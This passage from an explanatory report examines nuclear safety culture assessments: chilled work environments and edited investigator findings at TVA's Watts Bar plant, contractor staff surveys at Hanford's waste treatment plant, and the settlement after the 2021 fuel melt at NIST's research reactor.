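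On 11 November 2015, operators were restarting the first reactor after a maintenance outage. Water in a reactor's cooling system expands as it heats up, so operators drain some of it off, a process called letdown. They watch the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. RadWaste Monitor, a trade newsletter, reports that staff in the outage control centre, who coordinated the work, wanted the heat-up to continue without the normal letdown system. After consulting them, the operators took another drain path out of service and relied on a smaller backup. According to the NRC, the water level in the pressurizer then quickly rose out of control.

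The incident caused no accident. In 2020 the NRC issued fines totalling $903,471 over the startup and what TVA told the agency about it, but in 2021 it revised the violations and withdrew a finding of wilfulness. The incident still shows how weak the operators' position had become. A few months after the startup, several operators told outside consultants that they used to push back against such instructions "at a level 10", but now did so only at level 1.

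### Two complaints and a letter

The NRC learned of possible procedural violations during the startup in late November. In December someone at Watts Bar told the agency that the plant had problems with raising and addressing safety issues, and the NRC began inspections and interviews. On 4 January 2016 the inspector general received a hotline complaint about a chilled and hostile environment in the operations department, and his investigators passed what they learned to the NRC.

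A week later, managers took a senior reactor operator off shift duty shortly after he had raised a safety concern. They cited a performance problem from more than three weeks earlier. His colleagues saw the removal as retaliation, and so did NTD and an outside consultant who investigated for TVA. TVA's internal investigators disagreed.

The 2009 order was written for situations like this, requiring TVA to consider how staff would interpret an employment action. TVA did not properly carry out that review at Watts Bar from November 2014 to August 2016, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Order Outlines TVA Corrective Actions* (2017). A proper review might not have changed the managers' decision, but it should have made them consider the effect on the rest of the control room first.

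The NRC sent its letter on 23 March 2016. The NRC's *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016) states that the operations department had a chilled work environment, where employees feared retaliation and felt that management did not address their concerns. The NRC had found no serious safety violations, but it was worried that people outside the control room were unduly influencing licensed operators and that this had affected how they ran the plant.

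The letter also faults TVA's management for missing the signs. Information from the corrective action program, the employee concerns program and other sources had given managers opportunities to notice changes in the safety culture, but they had not fully acknowledged or acted on it. The NRC asked TVA to conduct an in-depth assessment and to send a plan within 30 days that would:

1. describe immediate steps to ensure acceptable performance while the assessment was under way
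2. explain how people independent of the affected department would conduct the assessment
3. evaluate how effectively TVA had carried out the 2009 order, given current conditions
4. explain how TVA would find out whether other departments had the same problem
5. set out corrective actions and ways to measure whether they worked
6. address how effective the corrective action and employee concerns programs had been

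The second request dealt with a weakness in TVA's earlier investigations, which managers had been able to influence. The third forced TVA to look back at promises it had made more than six years earlier. The letter did not require a new survey, and the NRC let TVA use recent surveys and evaluations in the assessment.

### TVA's objections

TVA did not dispute that operations had a chilled work environment, and accepted that management had helped to create it. But in a February 2017 letter it rejected much of NTD's report and objected to how the inspector general had gathered the evidence. Armed investigators had conducted the interviews and questioned some people several times. TVA said the investigators had reportedly used threats, bullying and profanity. It also said that assessors of a work environment normally ask everyone a consistent set of questions, and that the investigators had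 not done so.

NTD had not attended the interviews, so it could not judge firsthand how credible the interviewees were. The inspector general also refused to show TVA the interview reports, so TVA's managers could not check quotations or look for favourable evidence that NTD had left out. TVA argued that only the NRC had the authority and expertise to judge a nuclear plant's work environment. Its chief executive, Bill Johnson, told the Associated Press (2017) that the report did not describe the current state of the plant.

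Some of these criticisms are strong. NTD acknowledged that its review was not a standard safety culture assessment. The interviews show what some people experienced, but not how common it was. A person facing an armed investigator may also say what they think the investigator wants to hear. Stories from a single witness, including the one about discipline over survey answers, deserve particular caution.

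TVA's objections weaken the rest of the case much less. The Synergy rankings, the pulsing results, the panel's reports and the successive versions of the fire investigation all came from TVA's own files. The inspector general also pointed out that both the NRC and TVA's outside assessors had used other methods and reached many of the same conclusions.

### Detection or response

In its letter to the inspector general, TVA said that its employee concerns staff had first identified a possible unacceptable work environment in January 2016. Two years earlier, Synergy had reported that Watts Bar ranked in the industry's bottom tenth for early signs of such an environment. The survey had therefore detected the warning signs, and the first failure was TVA's response, which spared the managers whom staff had blamed.

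TVA was partly right that the trouble in operations was recent. Its investigators traced the trouble to how managers introduced the new discipline measures in June 2015, and a 2013 survey could not have predicted how operators would react to them. But the survey had shown that trust was already low. Managers who took it seriously would have had good reason to be careful about introducing stricter discipline and a tight outage schedule at the same time.

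By then TVA had also become worse at detecting fear among its staff. It had replaced its nuclear survey with one that had no benchmarks, and its review board had stopped interviewing staff about safety culture. If the manager's account is true, a senior leader had tried to punish people for honest answers. Responding to a bad survey this way may raise the next score while making workers more afraid.

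## Watts Bar after the letter: who controls an assessor the company pays

On 22 April 2016, TVA answered the NRC's letter with a plan of 51 actions. It had already completed 25 and promised most of the rest by the end of September. TVA's *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016) announced a new site vice president, whose predecessor stayed at Watts Bar to handle strategic planning, and a temporary executive who would monitor how the site's leaders behaved. TVA also planned a board to review proposed disciplinary actions, and refresher training for the whole site. Employee concerns staff would question a tenth of the operations department every month for a year.

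NTD, the consulting firm that reviewed the case for the TVA Office of the Inspector General, doubted that any improvement would last. It complained that none of the 51 actions dealt directly with intimidation and retaliation by senior managers, and that TVA's own staff would measure whether the plan worked. The first complaint is a little unfair, since replacing the site vice president was a fairly direct step, and some staff told investigators that the new one was more approachable. The second was harder to answer, and TVA hired outside assessors four months later.

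The NRC had asked for an assessment by people independent of the operations department. TVA replied that it had chosen its teams from outside the Watts Bar organisation. But its initial review team of seven, which reported in March, included the plant's licensing director, its leadership development manager and a TVA lawyer. After the NRC's letter, TVA formed another team to look for root causes. That team included Watts Bar's employee concerns manager, and its management sponsor also chaired the monitoring panel that had missed the problem.

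The root cause team finished on 3 May and reported "no evidence of a chilled work environment" in any other department at Watts Bar. At a public meeting three weeks later, TVA showed the NRC a slide stating that the chilled environment was confined to operations.

### The investigation that TVA's staff rewrote

Much of TVA's thinking came from an investigation it had commissioned before the NRC's letter. In early 2016 someone told the employee concerns program in confidence that the operations department had a chilled work environment. The program hired two outsiders to investigate: a former TVA manager with over 40 years in the industry, and a specialist with 20 years' experience in safety culture and employee concerns.

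The investigators began with 45 people chosen at random from the five operating crews. All 45 said they would take a safety or quality concern to their supervisor or up the chain of command, so a survey that asked only about willingness to report would have found no problem in the department. But a third were not confident that they could raise such a concern without retaliation, and for concerns of any kind, the share was 49 percent. Thirty-eight percent had received a negative reaction after raising an issue, and 66 percent knew someone else who had.

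The operators also rated their trust in each level of management from 1 to 5. Unit supervisors averaged 4.9, shift managers 4.47, the department's senior managers 3.22, the plant manager 2.6 and the site vice president 1.91.

The investigators presented these results to several of the people the operators distrusted, including the site vice president and the plant manager. According to NTD, the managers rejected the idea that some employees were reluctant to raise issues for fear of retaliation. One investigator later said that the managers were in "disbelief" and disliked hearing that management had contributed to the problem. They did not invite him back to present the next set of interviews, which covered the rest of the department and some staff of the outage control centre. He believed this was because of his earlier presentation, but that is only his interpretation. The results of the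 later interviews were much milder, and the root cause team discussed only those.

The employee concerns staff then edited the investigators' report several times and removed the words "chilled work environment". The investigators insisted on using "chill" or "chilled", but the staff allowed this only in quotations from the person who had made the complaint. The program's manager wrote the six-page executive summary, which introduced the term "degraded work environment". NTD could find no earlier use of the term at TVA, in the NRC's rules or in the industry's guidance.

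TVA's review team used the term 11 times in its March report, and the root cause team used it 28 times. Root cause team members gave the inspector general's investigators eight different definitions of it. One person called it a "catch-all phrase". Another said the team used it only to distinguish the trouble in maintenance from the chilled environment in operations, but the team applied it to operations many times.

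Unlike a chilled work environment, a "degraded" one has no official definition and no regulatory consequences. NTD believed that the term was useful to TVA only for this reason. It also criticised instructions from TVA's lawyers about the wording, which in its view allowed employee concerns staff to conclude that a department was not chilled, but not that it was.

TVA rejected this criticism. It said it had used descriptive language for conditions that had no standard name, and that any reader could tell a "degraded" environment was unhealthy. A law firm TVA hired found the lawyers' advice consistent with industry practice. TVA also pointed out to the NRC that it had acknowledged in its reports that some operators feared retaliation.

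TVA was right that a workplace can be unhealthy for reasons other than retaliation, such as exhaustion or poor communication. But the outside investigators had found fear of retaliation among the operators and wanted to use the standard term for it. TVA's staff changed the investigators' conclusion but left in many of the problems they had described, so an executive who read only the summary would have got the program manager's view instead of the investigators'.

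### What other departments had told TVA

The outside investigators covered only operations and the outage control centre. To find out whether other departments had the same problem, TVA's employee concerns staff questioned about 30 percent of the plant's other employees in March 2016. NTD reproduced some of the results:

| Department | Can raise any concern without fear of retaliation | Feel free to approach any level of management | Have seen behaviour that does not support a healthy safety culture |
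|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 55% | 36% | 91% |
| Chemistry | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Security | 34% | – | 67% |
| Engineering | 67% | – | 66% |
| Radiation protection | – | – | 78% |

These questions covered any problem or concern, so someone who answered no might still have reported a safety fault. First-line supervisors agreed that they and their staff would raise a nuclear safety concern, though most were comfortable taking it no higher than their superintendent. But only a third of respondents in the security department felt safe from retaliation, which is hard to reconcile with TVA's statement that the department showed "no evidence" of a chilled environment.

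The maintenance figures may be too favourable because some of the department's instrument and control workers refused to take part. After a third attempt to question them, one told the interviewer, "Don't you get it? We're not going to talk to you." Another flipped his badge over his shoulder so that nobody could identify him as refusing. Three times, employees asked to meet the interviewer in secret. TVA's staff recorded all this in an attachment to the root cause report, but the team did not count it as evidence of fear.

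The interviewers worked for the employee concerns program, which even supervisors distrusted. Of 15 first-line supervisors, 12 did not see it as a place to take concerns, and 11 of those preferred the inspector general. In an August 2016 evaluation by the inspector general, half of the program's own staff did not feel safe raising nuclear safety, technical or quality concerns. In other interviews, three out of four felt unsafe raising concerns, and NTD concluded from this 75 percent that the group itself had a chilled work environment. Four people are too few for a percentage to mean much, but if even two or three were afraid, they were poorly placed to tell senior managers that the plant's other workers were afraid too.

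### What the NRC and a second set of consultants found

In August 2016, with an NRC inspection due the next month, TVA hired the consulting firm Conger & Elsea to assess the work environment, the root cause analysis and the April response. The firm interviewed more than a tenth of the plant's employees, from every level and department. It found warning signs of a chilled environment beyond operations and recommended reopening the root cause analysis, according to TVA's *Update to the Tennessee Valley Authority's Response to NRC Letter* (2017). TVA had had the 34 percent figure for security since March. In October it revised the analysis and concluded that the security and work management departments also showed characteristics of a chilled environment.

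NRC inspectors spoke to 136 people at the plant in September, in 22 interviews and 17 focus groups whose members they picked at random from eight departments. The inspection report, NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2016), describes some improvement in operations, where licensed operators felt free to do their jobs without undue outside pressure. But the inspectors found substantial weaknesses across several departments. Nearly everyone was willing to raise a nuclear safety concern, yet nearly half thought doing so might lead to retaliation, and most did not believe the company would review concerns promptly or resolve them properly.

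Many employees were unwilling to raise concerns they considered unrelated to nuclear safety. When the inspectors asked for examples, staff mentioned faulty procedures, work orders closed before the work was finished, and long-standing equipment faults, all of which could affect nuclear safety. An employer who asks only about "nuclear safety concerns" may therefore get reassuring answers from people who keep quiet about a faulty procedure.

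The inspectors also learned why staff might distrust the surveys. Most staff said they could answer honestly, but many did not regard the employee concerns program's short "pulsing" surveys as anonymous because they confused them with others that asked for their work unit, length of service, age range and gender. Most could not recall hearing the results of any survey or seeing changes before the next one arrived.

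A follow-up inspection that ended in December concentrated on supervisors and managers. All of the 28 people interviewed were willing to raise nuclear safety concerns and felt free to take them to their direct supervisors, and many reported progress. But the inspectors confirmed that the problems extended beyond operations. In NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2017), published in March, they explained how TVA had misread its own data:

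- The share of staff who said that their work environment encouraged people to voice concerns and differing views fell from 89 percent in 2015 to 69 percent in March 2016, but the root cause team still found no evidence of a chilled environment outside operations.
- Operations' scores seemed to improve between February and March 2016. The program was surveying one shift at a time, however, so the change may only have reflected different people's views.
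- TVA's standard was that more than 90 percent of answers on key questions should be "always" or "often". The 2015 results missed it on six of seven questions, and senior managers sometimes counted "sometimes" as a favourable answer too.

Between April and August 2016, the monitoring panel never rated the environment for raising concerns as a strength. In September, the site's leaders called it a strength, reasoning that all employees felt comfortable raising concerns and that nobody could name anyone who did not. They did not mention the survey results or the NRC's letter. In October, the panel included more workers from outside management and gave lower ratings for many traits. TVA's staff suspected that the earlier ratings had been too generous, rather than that the culture had suddenly become worse.

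The NRC had found similar weaknesses in TVA's formal investigations. In about half the root cause analyses since the previous inspection, TVA had broken its own rule that the people who carry out or approve an analysis should be independent of the event. Senior managers at Watts Bar had approved both versions of the analysis of the chilled environment, although senior managers had helped create that environment. The NRC could not cite TVA for this because no NRC rule requires this independence.

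### A broken order and a new one

The NRC did have grounds to act on Watts Bar's failure to properly conduct the reviews of employment actions that the 2009 order required. TVA had the same procedure at Sequoyah, Browns Ferry and Watts Bar. Its own records showed that the site vice presidents at the first two plants reviewed disciplinary cases for their effect on the work environment, but the one at Watts Bar did not.

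The NRC also found that TVA's April 2016 response was inaccurate. TVA had reported completing a review of how well it had carried out the 2009 order, but an audit of the main requirement was still under way, and TVA later closed the task without finishing the review. The NRC treated this as a violation at the lowest of its four severity levels. The agency had relied on the statement when deciding how much extra oversight Watts Bar needed.

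Meanwhile, people kept taking their concerns outside the company. In 2016 the NRC received 34 allegations about Watts Bar, the most for any US site, and 18 about Sequoyah, the second most. Sixteen of the Watts Bar allegations came in the last four months of the year, after TVA had carried out many of its corrective actions. The inspector general took this as a bad sign. Some of the rise may have come from the NRC's September visit, since inspectors tell focus groups how to submit specific concerns privately. But Sequoyah's total suggests that distrust extended beyond Watts Bar.

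TVA chose mediation over the broken order, as it had in 2009. NRC's *Confirmatory Order* (2017), issued on 27 July, covers all three plants. Under its terms, as Occupational Health & Safety summarises them, TVA had to:

- obtain independent audits and assessments to monitor whether it carried out the corrective actions and whether they worked
- brief all employees and contractors who do NRC-regulated work, and hold a meeting for all staff at every site
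- provide more training on employee protection, safety culture and the work environment
- change its work processes to establish and maintain a safety-conscious work environment

By then, TVA had set up a panel of executives to check personnel actions for retaliation and hired safety culture advisers. It had also promised the NRC an independent assessment of Watts Bar by September 2017 that would include a survey and focus groups, and a public meeting on the results.

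The new order put more weight on checking results than the 2009 order, which did not require anyone from outside to check whether managers were still following the disciplinary review process five years later. Lochbaum (2017) compared the two orders for the Union of Concerned Scientists in *Tennessee Valley Authority's Nuclear Safety Culture Déjà vu*. As his title suggests, the obvious objection is that the NRC was responding to a broken agreement with another agreement.

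TVA was still briefing the NRC on its progress in October 2018, according to *Public Meeting Held Re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*, a notice from the Southeast Compact Commission, a group of southern states that cooperate on radioactive waste. The NRC was also investigating whether TVA employees deliberately gave it inaccurate information or violated plant procedures. NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2020) records that the agency finished investigating in May 2019 and sent TVA a list of apparent violations in March 2020. That list led to the fines over the November 2015 startup. The fines did not concern the rewritten investigation.

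### The ways a company can control its assessor

A company that pays for an assessment may also select the assessor, set the scope, keep the raw data, edit the text and receive the findings first. At Watts Bar in February 2016, the employee concerns program chose the two investigators and limited them to operations and the outage control centre. Program staff edited the investigators' report, and the site's senior managers heard the findings before anyone outside TVA. The root cause team could then leave out the interviews with the 45 shift workers. The figures from those interviews became public only because the inspector general, who did not answer to TVA's managers, had the power to obtain documents and question the investigators.

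The NRC's earlier orders dealt with some of these kinds of control and ignored others. In all three cases below, the company paid:

| | Millstone, 1996 | Davis-Besse, 2004 | TVA, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | The company proposed a firm and the NRC approved it | The company chose, and told the NRC the names and qualifications 90 days ahead | TVA chose |
| Scope | Oversight of the company's whole plan for employee concerns, with unfettered access to the site | Four subjects named in the order, with the assessment plans sent to the NRC in advance | Surveys comparable with one from February 2009 |
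| Delivery of findings | To the NRC and the company at the same time | The company sent them to the NRC within 45 days of each assessment | Available to the NRC within 60 days after TVA had developed its corrective actions |

The 2009 deadline was especially weak because the 60 days began only when TVA had decided what to do about the results. A slow plan would also delay the NRC's access to the survey, and by then TVA would have settled on its own interpretation. Delivering the report to the company and the regulator at the same time, as at Millstone, makes it much harder for the company to change the wording before the regulator sees it, although managers could still pressure an assessor over a draft.

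Access to the raw data matters because an accurate summary may still omit the one department where people are afraid. The NRC's inspectors at Davis-Besse checked the consultants' conclusions against a sample of their data, and the inspectors at Watts Bar found the misread surveys by going back to the detailed results. If the assessor keeps the interview notes and survey answers, the regulator can check for omissions without asking the company for these records, and the company's managers cannot search them for clues about who said what.

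### Whether the company should pay

The case for letting licensees pay starts with the NRC's view that they have primary responsibility for safety. A company that commissions an assessment has to arrange access and staff time, and may find it harder to dismiss the findings of a firm it chose. Assessors paid by companies have also often reported bad news. Little Harbor criticised Millstone's managers in public, Synergy ranked Watts Bar in the industry's bottom tenth, and Conger & Elsea contradicted TVA's claim that only operations had a problem. Even the two investigators whose report TVA's staff rewrote had found that people feared raising concerns and had tried to say so.

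But these examples come from plants that the NRC or an inspector general was already examining. If a consultant wrote a gentle report about a plant that nobody else was investigating, there would be little sign that anything was wrong. Conger & Elsea also knew that NRC inspectors would soon interview the same workforce, so a flattering assessment would have been risky. The investigator who was not invited back lost little, but another consultant who hoped for more work from TVA could have concluded that critical findings might jeopardize it.

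An assessor whom managers do not pay does not necessarily produce a better assessment either. The inspector general chose NTD, which had no need to please TVA's managers and criticised them freely. But NTD relied on the inspector general's interviews, which were not designed to measure how common fear was. The two investigators hired by the employee concerns program put a consistent set of questions to a random sample, so the company's assessors produced better evidence of how common fear was. The inspector general later asked TVA's board to hire nuclear experts independent of management to examine the company's response to the letter, and the board agreed to hire one. TVA would still pay the expert, but the managers under examination would not be the client.

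On this evidence, letting the company pay the assessor seems less dangerous than letting it choose the assessor and control the text. A regulator could have the company pay but approve the assessing firm, receive the full report when the company does, have access to the underlying data, and require the assessor to write the summary. It could also bar the firm from other work for the company for a period, as the Millstone contract did. These safeguards would take some NRC staff time, mostly for vetting firms and checking samples of their work.

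None of them would make a company act on what it learned. In 2016, TVA's outside reviewers questioned the independence of its teams and found that TVA had documented a review of only four of the ten actions the 2009 order required. The NRC counted at least seven times that TVA failed to enter such issues in its corrective action program, where someone would have had to track them until they were fixed. The Millstone order had dealt with that problem twenty years earlier by requiring the company to respond to every recommendation its overseers made.

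## The Hanford waste plant and the problem of surveying contractor staff

The operators at Watts Bar worked for the company that held the NRC licence, but many people at nuclear sites work for contractors. One of the fullest records of surveys among contractor staff comes from the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant at Hanford in Washington State, a construction project that the NRC does not oversee. The plant is meant to turn much of the site's 56 million gallons of radioactive waste into glass.

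The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the plant. Bechtel National began building it in 2001, and URS later became its main subcontractor. DOE's local Office of River Protection supervises the work. The NRC generally has no authority over DOE's sites, so DOE is both the customer and the main safety regulator. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small independent federal agency, investigates and advises DOE but cannot order it to make changes.

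### The whistleblower and Recommendation 2011-1

Walter Tamosaitis, a senior URS engineer at Hanford, questioned whether Bechtel had met a contract milestone that earned it a multi-million-dollar bonus. His lawyer said URS then moved him to a basement cubicle and gave him no meaningful work, according to EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has ‘Atmosphere Adverse’ to Safety* (2011). His complaint reached the Board in 2010 and prompted an investigation.

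DOE investigated first. The head of its cleanup programme requested a review in July 2010, and DOE's internal oversight office carried it out in August and September. The Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Review, Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant Project* (2010) concluded that the project's processes had resolved many safety issues openly and with good records. It found one lapse, in which managers had closed a disputed technical issue before meeting all the criteria. Most interviewees said they were comfortable raising safety concerns, and the reviewers thought Bechtel had the framework for a strong safety culture.

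The Board disagreed, and published *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* in June 2011 as its Recommendation 2011-1. *Status of DOE/Richland Operations Office Safety Culture* (Parsons, 2012) summarises the Board's two findings, that the plant had a chilled atmosphere and that managers at both DOE and the contractor suppressed technical dissent. The Board urged DOE to put its most senior leaders in charge of fixing these problems and to find out whether other sites had them too.

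Bechtel then selected and paid for its own assessors. That November, the Independent Safety and Quality Culture Assessment Team (2011) reported many of the same problems as the Board, but saw no widespread evidence of a chilled atmosphere.

### Why DOE's second assessment was harsher

DOE's oversight office returned between September and December 2011 with outside safety culture experts. They used much the same mix of methods as the consultants at Davis-Besse. The Office of Enforcement and Oversight's *Assessment of the Nuclear Safety Culture and Management of Nuclear Safety Concerns* (2012) reported that many contractor groups were reluctant to raise safety concerns and that some feared retaliation. Staff in DOE's local office did not fear retaliation but still did not find it easy to raise concerns.

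Several differences between the two reviews probably explain the change. Much of the 2010 review dealt with how the project recorded and resolved issues, but a project can handle reported issues well while its workers leave others unreported. The oversight office also recognised that it had little expertise in behavioural science. Before the second assessment, it studied how the NRC and several power companies carried out such assessments, and hired a specialist firm to help collect and analyse the data.

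The two results can also be partly reconciled. Most interviewees could have been comfortable in 2010 even if a few groups were afraid, and the 2011 team found large cultural differences between groups. Fear may have grown by 2011, because the workforce had spent a year hearing about Tamosaitis. DOE has no comparable survey from 2010, so it cannot tell whether the culture got worse or the 2011 team's method was better at detecting fear.

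### The same workforce in 2014 and 2015

DOE repeated the assessment twice, using the same methods:

| Published | Who did the work | Survey respondents | Result for contractor staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | DOE's oversight office | – | Framework for a strong safety culture in place |
| January 2012 | The same office with outside experts | 139 at DOE's local office; contractor figure not given here | Reluctance to speak up in many groups, fear of retaliation in some |
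| June 2014 | The same office with outside experts | 95 at DOE's local office, 572 contractor staff | Little change in many groups; confusion over too many new initiatives |
| June 2015 | Mostly DOE's own staff; an outside firm ran the survey | 148 at DOE's local office, 530 contractor staff | Marked improvement, with some old fears remaining |

Fletcher and Nartker (2014), in *ORP Employees Concerned Over New Mgmt. Approach for Bechtel at WTP*, reported the 2014 results under a headline about how little progress years of effort had achieved. A year later the contractor's scores had risen on almost every question. Department of Energy's *Follow-up Assessment of Safety Culture at the Hanford Site* (2015) gives averages on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent):

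| Statement, shortened | Contractor, 2014 | Contractor, 2015 | DOE office, 2011 | DOE office, 2014 | DOE office, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can openly challenge management decisions | 3.08 | 3.53 | 3.01 | 2.81 | 3.23 |
| I can approach management with concerns | 3.40 | 4.02 | 3.55 | 3.56 | 3.77 |
| Concerns raised are addressed | 3.32 | 3.63 | 3.96 | 3.45 | 3.22 |
| Management does not tolerate retaliation | 4.07 | 4.02 | 4.31 | 4.27 | 3.63 |

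The bottom row is unreliable. In 2011 and 2014 the survey asked whether management tolerated retaliation, so a low number was good. In 2015 it asked whether people agreed that management did not tolerate it, a change DOE officials later said was inadvertent. DOE reversed the old scores to compare them, but some people may have understood the two versions differently. The apparent drop at DOE's own office could reflect a real rise in fear or just the new wording.

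DOE invited everyone in its local office and a random sample of 35 percent of contractor staff, stratified to cover different groups. It reported an overall response rate of 64 percent, which is the midpoint between 77 percent for its own office and 51 percent for the contractor. Because the contractor sample was much larger, the overall rate calculated from the respondent counts is about 55 percent. Nearly half of the invited contractor staff did not answer, and people who are afraid to raise concerns may be overrepresented among them.

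The contractor figures also combine Bechtel's staff with those of URS and smaller subcontractors. On a separate rating of communication between departments, construction workers averaged 2.1 and other contractor staff 3.5, a gap that the combined score of 2.88 hides. Some interviewees believed that smaller subcontractors had lower safety standards than Bechtel. Separate survey results for each employer could have tested this.

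In interviews, some construction workers described fears that would be easy to miss in the survey averages. As in earlier years, some believed that raising safety or quality concerns affected who got laid off or promoted. Others were reluctant to report minor injuries because they expected blame and a drug test, or thought a report would count against them in the next round of layoffs. Turnover also makes the improvement harder to interpret. Some interviewees said 500 people had been hired in 18 months, so part of the rise may have come from people who were not there in 2014.

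The Board's staff visited Hanford in July 2018 to check on progress. A year later the Board closed Recommendation 2011-1, concluding that DOE had adequately addressed the underlying causes, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019).

### The self-assessments at other sites

DOE used two methods to find out whether Hanford's problems existed elsewhere. Its oversight office assessed four construction projects and the whole of the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas. DOE offices and contractors at 12 sites also assessed their own work environments in 2013 and 2014. GAO examined the results at the request of senators and published *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016).

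GAO considered the independent assessments generally sound. Outside experts ran the surveys, asked consistent questions and got response rates of 62 to 92 percent. At four of the five locations, only 60 to 70 percent of contractor respondents agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation. The 30 to 40 percent who did not agree are a large share, but they were not necessarily afraid, since some may have had no opinion.

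The self-assessments were much weaker. DOE's oversight office evaluated them between May and December 2013 and reported in February 2014 that:

- people with little survey experience had written many of the questionnaires, often without testing them
- some questions were leading, or asked about two things at once
- some staff doubted that their answers were anonymous, for instance because the computer's sign-on screen warned that their activity might be monitored
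- one organisation thought a 25 percent response rate was good
- several summaries played down or omitted evidence of fear that appeared in the body of the report

The oversight office therefore warned against drawing firm conclusions about DOE's sites as a whole. Three months later, DOE published a consolidated report that left out the warning and said the self-assessments provided "valuable insights".

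GAO found similar faults in surveys that sites had run on their own initiative. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, 18 of 97 employees answered one such survey. Responses had dropped within hours, after someone asked whether the electronic folder holding the completed forms would protect people's identities. At Hanford, DOE had to abandon a 2012 survey when it emerged that answers could be traced to individuals. After the relaunch, a contractor employee who had helped design the survey heard that managers were pressing staff for favourable answers. The consultant then destroyed the written comments, possibly to protect anonymity, and gave DOE a summary that officials found of little use.

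DOE had not defined what counted as a good survey result either. Between 2012 and 2014, 63 to 74 percent of respondents to Bechtel's surveys said they could raise concerns without fear of the consequences, and Bechtel drew positive conclusions. In DOE's 2014 assessment, 72 to 80 percent of respondents agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation, and the assessors marked the subject as needing attention. The questions differed, but Bechtel was satisfied with generally lower figures than those that worried the assessors.

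GAO recommended that an independent third party design and run regular evaluations, with safeguards for anonymity, and that DOE make sure contractors acted on the results. DOE agreed, though its officials had told GAO that contractors were better placed to assess their own culture and would get better at it with practice. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016), a web page that GAO still updates, lists the recommendation as only partially addressed. DOE has since reviewed the quality of contractors' surveys at several sites and planned to report the lessons in 2026. Those reviews may improve the questionnaires, but contractors remain in charge of measuring whether their own staff are afraid to raise concerns.

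The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation* (2023) found that the Hanford waste plant had a well-documented programme, with committed managers and surveys every two years. But the contractor had substantially reworded several tested questions without retesting them, and nobody running the survey had training in survey methods. The 2021 response rate was 58 percent, the lowest of three surveys. The contractor's report did not break this rate down by group, so readers could not tell whether a reassuring score for electricians, for example, came from most of them or only a few.

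### Why contractors are hard to survey at NRC-licensed plants

An operating reactor has a smaller contractor workforce than Hanford for most of the year, but when it shuts down to refuel it brings in hundreds of extra contractors, who may stay only a few weeks. If a plant has a 30-day outage every 18 months and opens a two-week survey on a random date, the survey has about an 8 percent chance of overlapping with an outage. The chance may be lower in practice, because managers have good reason not to survey staff during their busiest month.

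Even a well-timed survey may not reach these workers. A plant usually has e-mail addresses for its permanent staff, but a visiting pipefitter may have no company account. Only the pipefitter's employer may have an up-to-date list of who is on site. Several surveys at NRC-licensed plants left such people out by design. The Davis-Besse consultants invited permanent, full-time staff, and the only contractors in INPO's 2010 survey were long-term ones. Millstone did better in November 1997, when contractors supplied a third of the answers to its survey about leaders.

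Contract workers who receive a questionnaire have more reason than permanent staff to be careful with their answers. Their next job may depend on the plant's managers asking for them again, and a manager who wants to punish a worker need only leave the name off the next outage list. Because nobody is fired, retaliation is harder to prove. The worker's employer also has reason to discourage complaints, since it wants the plant to renew its contract.

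Survey questions about "management" are also ambiguous, because the word could mean the worker's foreman, the contractor's site manager or the plant's owner, and a worker might trust one and fear another. DOE's assessors at Hanford asked interviewees to specify which organisation they meant, but a questionnaire's wording has to make the distinction clear.

Hanford's contractor reaches construction workers who lack computers by scheduling groups of them to take the survey during working hours, as RIS 2005-18 advises. An administrator reads each question aloud while a screen displays it, and workers answer with handheld clickers that are not linked to their names. DOE's reviewers called this a best practice, though workers in a small crew may still worry that managers will see their crew's results separately. A plant could hold similar sessions near the end of an outage, when workers have seen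 how supervisors respond to concerns, and report the response rate for each employer with enough workers to protect their identities.

### What the NRC asks about contractors

The ban on retaliation protects contractors' employees as well as the licensee's, which is why the NRC could act over the contractor who lost his job at Browns Ferry in 2005. Two NRC policy statements, neither of them binding, also address contractors. The 1996 statement holds licensees responsible for the work environment their contractors maintain. The later one, on safety culture, covers organisations "performing or overseeing regulated activities", which includes contractors doing such work as well as plant owners.

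The NRC's binding 2017 order required TVA to brief contractors, among others. A briefing can tell an outage worker where to take a concern, but TVA could meet that requirement without asking any contractor whether they would be afraid to raise one. Contractors can still take allegations to the NRC, but only if they know about the agency and are willing to risk losing their next job.

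## The NIST research reactor, and which survey results the public may read

DOE published the results of its survey of contractor staff at Hanford. But at plants that hold an NRC licence, the owner usually keeps the survey reports, and the public sees only the parts that inspectors mention. One exception is a research reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Some of its fuel melted in 2021, and the settlement that followed required three outside safety culture assessments, all of which the NRC put online.

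### The loose fuel element

The reactor supplies neutrons for scientific experiments. On 4 January 2021, during a refuelling shutdown, operators rearranged the fuel elements, each of which has to latch into a grid. According to the NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License of National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2022), one element latched at first but probably came loose when operators checked its height. The evening shift then did another check incorrectly and missed the problem.

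When operators started the reactor on 3 February, the element was tilted and sat three or four inches too high. It heated past the safety limit of 842°F (450°C) and partly melted. Instruments detected radiation in the exhaust stack, and the reactor shut down automatically. Six workers had radioactive contamination on their bodies or clothes. Very little radioactive material escaped from the building, and NRC inspectors concluded that the public had not been at risk.

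The NRC identified seven violations, five of which NIST had found and reported. They involved poor procedures, the failed check, and new refuelling tools that had made it impossible to verify the latch properly, but not retaliation. The NRC also blamed weaknesses in safety culture. Because it had violations to enforce, it could negotiate a settlement that covered safety culture too, which it could not do at the University of Missouri's reactor.

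### What NIST agreed to

After mediation in May and June 2022, the NRC waived a fine of up to $432,000 and issued a confirmatory order on 1 August. NIST had to:

- hire an independent consultant within six months, using the NRC's criteria for assessors at power plants in serious trouble
- have the consultant survey employees, hold interviews and focus groups, and review anonymous reports
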